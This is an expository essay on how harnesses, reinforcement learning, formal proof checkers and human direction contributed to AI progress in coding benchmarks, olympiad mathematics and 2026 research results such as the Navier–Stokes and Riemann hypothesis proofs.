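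This contrast would explain most of the results. A bug fix has a clear end and the project's own tests give quick feedback, so a strong model can manage with a command line. In longer or less familiar work, the model has more chances to lose track, and a harness can still help with that. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied by 14 to 21 points between harnesses, about as much as GPT-4o's once did on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence therefore supports the claim that gains from harnesses are shrinking for bug fixing, but not yet for coding agents in general.

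### Training the harness's habits into the model

Strong models may also need less help because they have learned to do what harnesses used to do for them. For example, an early harness might always run the tests after an edit and send the model any errors. A developer can train a new model by reinforcement learning on thousands of practice projects, rewarding it when the final code passes, until it runs the tests without a reminder. Guo and colleagues call this internalization, and say that developers now train models in habits such as planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors.

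Dan and colleagues' experiment shows such habits. In each of the three harnesses, Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of theirs testing and building the code. With the harness, programming language and length of run held constant, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success for all three models. This correlation does not prove that the extra test caused the success, but it suggests that the useful habit now comes largely from the model.

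Internalization makes it harder to interpret the 24 points that mini-SWE-agent gained "when only the model changed", because part of that gain may come from the model learning to do work that hand-written code used to do. As with the searchless chess networks, when we test only the finished system, we attribute everything the model absorbed in training to the model itself.

The transfer can also tie a model to one harness. OpenAI made a version of GPT-5 specifically for Codex, and such a model may do worse in other harnesses for reasons unrelated to its general ability. Swapping harnesses therefore tests the fit between model and harness in addition to the quality of each. Zhang and colleagues doubt that internalization will make harnesses unnecessary, and point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved rather than simply removing them. A model still needs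 code to run its commands, and someone still has to decide which commands it may run.

### How long a task agents can complete

Benchmark percentages are hard to relate to practical work, particularly when scores approach the maximum within two years. METR therefore measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take.

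The method dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. If a job requires 80% reliability, this agent's horizon is one hour.

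*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

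As METR (2026) explains, a 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 27 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the figure does not measure how long an agent works alone.

The estimates are also imprecise, especially for long tasks. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the strongest agents could do most of the tasks, so there were too few failures to locate the task length at which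 they would fail half the time. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to fix this, but the human times for many of them are again estimates.

Critics have also objected to METR's harnesses. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in practical coding came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it because METR uses simpler software. METR had already tested both Claude Code and Codex. Its two usual harnesses are ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe adds a small search before each step: one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

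METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex, with ReAct and Triframe. METR repeatedly drew new random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

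The products may have been at a disadvantage because their designers expect a person to be present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to save its changes, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. A user could have told it to try something else. Claude Code may therefore still be useful to programmers, but the test makes it unlikely that the growth in METR's horizons would look very different with another good harness. Most of that growth probably comes from the models, including their reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

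How far the trend applies outside software is less certain. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement and that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, work that its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

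## Olympiad mathematics: learned guesses and formal engines

A coding agent's tests show only that a program works in the cases they cover. The proof checker Lean verifies every step of a mathematical argument, so a proof that passes is correct. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with systems built around Lean and a hand-built geometry engine. In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI both scored higher with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language and ran no formal engine during the contest.

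The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof.

### Adding a point to a triangle

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a hand-programmed deduction engine with a small language model. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the engine's two parts. One applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other turns statements about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and works out what follows. For example, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it finds that b = d, because both are half of a + c.

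The engine cannot add a new point to a figure, and many proofs need one. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of proving that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC and stops without reaching the conclusion.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching pairs of sides, since they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal.

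If the engine had again failed to find a proof, the model would have proposed another point. Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO required three added points. Because infinitely many points could be added, the program searches by keeping the 512 most promising sequences of proposals and extending them for up to 16 rounds.

The language model has 151 million weights and learned without any human proofs. To make its training problems, the researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the engine on each. Another procedure then traced each conclusion back to the points and facts used in its proof. Suppose a random figure contains the triangle above and the midpoint D. The engine uses D to derive that the angles at B and C are equal, but stating that result doesn't require D. The procedure therefore moves D from the problem to the solution, which gives the model an example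 of adding a helpful point. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which involved an added point. As in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, a computer produced the examples from rules that people wrote.

### What each part of AlphaGeometry added

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards, translated into the engine's language. They also ran the engine without the trained model. The hand-written heuristics in the table are templates that earlier researchers designed for adding points.

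| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 7 |
| Rules and hand-written heuristics | 9 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules, algebra and points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules, algebra and hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry: rules, algebra and the trained model | 25 |

Ordinary code with no learning solves 14 problems, more than half of AlphaGeometry's 25. The trained model adds 11, which is 7 more than the heuristics add, although the heuristics had 250 processors for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's run-time compute. How much a proposed point helps also depends on the engine that reasons from it. The same heuristics add two problems when the engine has only the rules, but four when it can also do algebra.

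AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems in each of three separate tests: with a fifth of its training data, with a search that kept 8 sequences instead of 512, and with a model trained only on the 9 million examples with added points. The last result suggests that a model proposes better points if it has first learned what the engine can derive without them.

Much of the trained model's seven-problem lead may reflect weak heuristics and a slow engine. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses no neural network and has an engine about 20 times faster. The program solved 25 of the 30 problems by adding points at random, and 28 with better heuristics. These heuristics check the figure's numerical coordinates for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle,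 and add those points. The paper also reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which lowers its total to 24.

A learned model was therefore not necessary for most of these problems. It may be necessary for harder ones, since the 30 problems have an average difficulty of only 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind's next version, solved all 30. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. It used a language model based on Gemini and ten times as much training data. Its engine was about 100 times faster, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, notes that the designers also extended the formal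 language, for example to describe the path of a moving point. These changes were made together, so the totals don't show how much of the gain came from better proposals.

### Lean as a source of reward

For problems outside geometry, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean one command, or tactic, at a time. Each tactic changes the known facts or the goals still to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows a tactic that fits the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. To find a prime larger than n, the tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible. Introducing p serves the same purpose as adding D did in the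 triangle.

Lean can provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning because it reliably checks every attempted proof. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic until the proof is complete, so a five-step proof scores −5 and a shorter one scores higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proving, the part with the longest proof determines the score. DeepSeek-R1's training on mathematics needed problems with known answers, but Lean can check a proof without a known answer or a reference proof. It also checks the whole argument, so a correct guess without a valid proof gets no credit.

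A Transformer with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and these estimates guide a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, including some written by people.

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but a prover needs many different statements to practise on, and few existed in Lean. DeepMind used another model to translate them. After general pretraining on code and mathematics, AlphaProof's development took the following compute, measured in days of work by one of Google's AI chips (TPU-days):

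| Stage | Material | TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human proofs | 300,000 steps from mathlib | about 10 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 1 million problems, turned into 80 million statements | about 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | Mostly the translated statements | about 80,000 |

Preparing the practice problems thus took more compute than learning to solve them. Experts also translated about 2,500 problems by hand to train the translator. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator produced a correct version 60% of the time. Mistranslated problems could still serve as practice, because AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement as written, and Lean can verify either result.

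For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can continue training on the problem and variants of it. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these with reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems.

| Method | Average compute per problem | Solved |
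|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Searching 360 times as long adds 10.5 points, and training on variants, with 100 times more compute than that longer search, adds another 10.2. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 problems take 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning run. The compute used on variants is hard to class as either training or run-time compute, because it changes the network's weights in order to answer particular questions.

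### The silver-medal score of 2024

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the two combinatorics problems was so awkward to express that they had no working version after a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on three of the five.

Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all the functions with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each, with the help of Python programs, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. With up to ten minutes of search per candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

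AlphaProof then proved the right answers to these three problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. Only five students had solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem, by adding a point E that made AEB a right angle. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one point short of gold.

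The result therefore combined learned networks, two hand-built formal systems, a great deal of search and expert translation. Learning was far from sufficient, but it was necessary for AlphaProof's share, because nobody had a hand-built engine for algebra and number theory as capable as the one for geometry.

### Gold-medal scores in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42. About 11% of the students earned gold that year, according to The Express Tribune. Both companies' models read the official problems and wrote proofs in natural language, within the students' time limits.

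OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's Alexander Wei as saying that the model had no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs for OpenAI. *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek described "very little IMO-specific work" beyond continued training of general-purpose models, and that the company attributed the result to advances in reinforcement learning and substantial run-time compute.

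DeepMind gave more detail, and its model had more preparation for the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that the model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. The model had received extra reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving. The team also gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs.

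Neither company published its model's size, the number of parallel attempts or the total compute. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had been involved, as The Himalaya Times (2025) reports. The time limit doesn't cap total compute, because a company can run many attempts at once. AlphaProof, which ran for days in 2024, may have used more or less chip time than the 2025 models.

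The companies also did not say how they rewarded proofs during training. Checking only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one that reaches the right answer, so they might have used Lean, another language model, human graders or some mixture to judge the proofs. People certainly contributed at DeepMind, since Luong and Lockhart thank 50 experts for data and evaluations.

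Whatever the companies added made a large difference. The Decoder reported that publicly available reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, fell short of a bronze medal on the same 2025 problems. Without the missing details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from better training and how much from more run-time compute.

### Whether the formal parts were dispensable

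The 2025 models used no proof checker or geometry engine during the contest, yet they outscored the 2024 systems and didn't need experts to translate the problems into a formal language. Working in natural language also let them attempt problems that are hard to state in Lean. AlphaProof had been weakest in combinatorics, where it solved only 20.3% of past IMO problems even after training on variants, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

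Formal tools may still have helped to train the 2025 models. In the earlier systems, these tools did much of their work before the contest. The geometry engine generated AlphaGeometry's training examples, and Lean checked AlphaProof's practice attempts. A language model trained on enough verified proofs might no longer need the checker, much as newer coding models run their tests without being prompted by the harness. DeepMind had the means to train a model this way, and Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who led AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the 2025 system.

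But that is only a possibility, because the theorem-proving data that Luong and Lockhart mention could consist entirely of proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind had also tested a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, with results it called promising, so the 2025 model need not have been based on AlphaProof. There is even less reason to assume that formal methods contributed to OpenAI's model. The public record supports the claim that formal engines supplied data and rewards for the 2024 systems, but it does not yet support the same claim about their successors.

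Language models have since reached the maximum score. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 contest. It is the lightest of three models in its family. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (The Standard) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. RedNote promised to release its model openly, which would let outsiders measure how its score changes with run-time compute.

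Proofs in ordinary language still need reliable checking. In 2024 Lean had verified AlphaProof's solutions before Gowers and Myers saw them, whereas in 2025 the graders had to find any errors themselves. Checking by hand is manageable for six problems whose solutions the organisers already know, but much harder for a long proof of something nobody has proved before.

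## Research mathematics in 2026: model, compute, proof checker and people

Between August and November 2026, language models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Two of them were Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each since 2000. The models had very different amounts of human help. In one project an employee who was not a mathematician mostly typed encouragement, while in another a professional mathematician guided the work for months. Some projects also used thousands of times more computing than others.

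Four of these projects have fairly detailed records of when the model, run-time compute, Lean, earlier human mathematics and live human direction each contributed. But nobody ran any of the projects as an experiment, so no ablations measure how much each factor mattered.

### A new bound on the zeros of the zeta function

For a number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

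Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the standard estimate. A zero with real part β contributes an error of very roughly x^β. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line. If it is true, the error stays near √x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

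By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Jarred Sumner, the employee who was not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further instances of the model that each take part of a job. Two developed the main ideas, with suggestions from 13 others. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found none, another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

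Most of the components came from earlier papers. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later removed that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Bombieri.

Claude's own contribution was to treat the zeros on and off the line together. Zeros on the line correspond to directions in which a certain quadratic expression is positive, and zeros off the line to directions in which it is negative. Claude then used an inequality that gives a lower bound on the number of independent directions from only two averages. In the simplest inequality of this sort, a list of numbers with sum S and sum of squares Q has at least S²/Q nonzero entries. For example, if S is 10 and Q is 20, at least five entries are nonzero.

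In Anthropic's account, the subagents tested ideas with Python programs, compared them with known zeros, and reviewed one another's arguments. Lean played no part in the discovery. Claude and another employee wrote the Lean version later, while two of Anthropic's mathematicians were studying the result.

Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and contained no mathematics. They still mattered, since the first session had ended with nothing, and Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude past its initial doubts about making progress. But a harness that automatically prompted Claude to try again might have worked as well.

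The Riemann hypothesis itself remained open. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, it was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of density 1 they are

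∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The prize question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official rules accept a solution that uses an outside force, as long as the force is smooth.

It is easy to write down a velocity u that becomes infinite and then rearrange the equation to find the force it would need:

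f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Normally that force becomes infinite too. The hard part is choosing u so that the enormous terms on the right cancel and leave something smooth. OpenAI's solution does this with a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the staff did:

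1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. Some Navier–Stokes groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force.
3. They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
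4. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
5. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on to other groups. The group that succeeded had received such help.

That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had written about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Nobody has reported whether GPT-6 Astra could also have found the proof.

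All the problems together took about 300 billion output tokens. Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million and Claude's work on the zeta zeros about $1,550.

### Buckmaster's statement and OpenAI's account

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released results on closely related problems. They had worked together privately, with help from both companies' models, and showed that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

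In a statement that evening, Buckmaster credited the underlying strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. He wrote that they had started the programme, rather than he and Alpöge or a language model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method, which adds up an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, but the sum has a point of infinite speed. By 2023 the two mathematicians had used the method to make a version of the Euler equations break down, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work and seem to have found ways to smooth the force.

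Buckmaster describes slow progress for most of a year, then a sudden advance in August. He called the first model-generated proof of the Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean verified the result on 22 August.

Buckmaster also objected to how OpenAI had first described its project to the two of them. He says OpenAI's staff told them that the model had been given just the problem statement, with "very little human input". On a call, he says, he then learned that a whole team had worked on it, that the model had tackled easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt they had shown him. He knew of almost nobody else pursuing the route through a smooth force, and he did not believe that a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data,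 and was not accusing anyone.

In an account published the next day, OpenAI confirmed that its staff chose the problems, moved the agents and passed on insights. Contrary to his suspicion about the choice of route, the company says that it assigned every official version of the problem to some group, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It considers it unlikely, but does not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said the company's Euler proof used completely different methods from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method.

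In both accounts, people steered the work considerably, but neither account establishes how the agents came to the winning approach. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers themselves. The rumour also helped, because it suggested to OpenAI that current models could solve a Millennium problem. However the strategy reached the agents, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over several years without AI. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

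Lean was used to settle whether the result was true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem by itself, so the mismatch affects only the written proof. Readers who turn to the written proof to understand why the theorem is true cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

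### Several hundred results, mostly from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems, and for most of them nobody steered the model while it worked. Dent reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%.

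OpenAI claims that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and that another 27% solve special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By OpenAI's figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results important enough for a Fields Medal. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest are general proofs.

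An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The lower figure in October does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse, because a success rate depends on the problems as much as on the solver, and OpenAI's staff chose the problems. Selecting 4,000 open questions and stating them precisely took some human judgement, and the questions came from earlier mathematicians. After that, people mainly sorted and presented the output.

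The average result used about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That average covers the results and not the 3,600 or so attempts that led to none. If a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the computing behind each result was

3 hours × 4,000/372 ≈ 32 hours

which is still very little next to the Navier–Stokes run. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro means between 1 and 20 million tokens. Each of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens on average (130 billion divided by 10,000). One of those agents therefore did about as much work as the model needed for a typical October result.

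This shows that new mathematics doesn't always need enormous run-time compute. We still can't conclude that the Navier–Stokes problem could have been solved without it, because nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 problems a large group of agents would have solved.

At release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. For many results, then, the model wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical language before anyone had a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November several AI results had needed to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate.

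### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge returned to number theory in the autumn, and on 20 November he released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from his four-page announcement, which gives more detail than most such documents about who contributed what.

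The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems take the place of the whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points indirectly. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every point of interest, and zero to a high order, meaning that its first several derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree d that is zero to order m at each of N points must satisfy

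mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

With degree 1,000 and order 50, for example, there can be at most 20 points. The higher the order, the tighter the limit.

The whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a high-order zero, because there is no natural way to differentiate a number. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches from a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right analogous setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one extra order of the zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge says there were tens of such surprises and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

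In this case the expert chose the approach, and the model supplied many of the decisive steps within it. Alpöge's timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November, though he had been working with Claude for months. The first entry is an OpenAI result on Stepanov determinants from the day of the October release, so one of the starting points seems to have been an idea from a rival company's model. Aaronson notes that another AI result had already shown that every relevant zero lies within 3/8 of the line.

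The proof also relies on tools that number theorists developed over decades. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The difficult part uses theta lifts, Galois representations and results related to Iwasawa theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes. Standard analysis then shows that no zero can lie to the right of the critical line, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

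Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He announced that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. Even 60,000 pages is too long for any referee to check. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians needed two months to find a serious gap in it, and the version he eventually published was 129 pages long.

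With Lean, other people confirmed the Riemann proof in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they checked:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in mathlib, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
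3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared the final theorem with the version in mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but the checkers are ordinary programs, so the reliability of the checks doesn't depend on a language model.

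The four episodes used the same kinds of ingredient in very different proportions:

| | Zeta-zero bound | Navier–Stokes | October results | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live human direction | Encouragement | A team that moved agents and shared insights | One prompt in most cases | An expert who chose the approach |
| Earlier mathematics | Montgomery, Bombieri and later papers | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy | Varied with the problem | About 50 years of number theory, and recent AI results |
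| Agents | About 60 | About 10,000 | One in most cases | – |
| Output tokens | 31 million | 130 billion | Very roughly 1–20 million each | – |
| Lean | After the discovery | After the discovery | Complete proofs for 42% | The only published form |

### Marcus on what the Riemann proof depended on

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that learning needs help from symbolic systems, published a Substack essay titled *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that AI did not achieve it alone and, as far as he can tell, could not have.

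Marcus says the success depended on three things. An exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work. Lean, a symbolic system built to check proofs, verified it. Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, supplied definitions and theorems that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had spent years writing. Medicine, biology and business have no equivalent of Lean or mathlib, so Marcus doubts the success will carry over to them. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he regards as brute force applied to one special purpose.

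Most of that is right about this proof. Alpöge's account supports the claim about expert guidance, and without Lean nobody would have had good reason to believe a 60,000-page argument. Marcus also said he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. That is harder to accept, because Alpöge describes one of its starting ideas as new and "shocking", and the Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to its new ideas. Marcus wrote very early, and he repeated the 250,000-page figure before Alpöge withdrew it.

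The other episodes show that research mathematics does not in general depend on an expert. Sumner supplied no mathematics, yet Claude improved a bound that specialists had worked on for decades. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems with nobody directing it after the first prompt. Experts still mattered in both cases, because they had written the earlier papers and they read the finished proofs.

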